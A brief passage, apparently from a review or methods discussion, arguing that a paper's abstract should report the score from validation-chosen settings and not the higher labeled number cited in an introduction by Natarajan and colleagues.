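People still rely on the higher number when it is labeled, as Natarajan and colleagues did in their introduction. Someone who reads only the abstract won't see a label in a table, so the abstract should report the score from the settings chosen on validation data.
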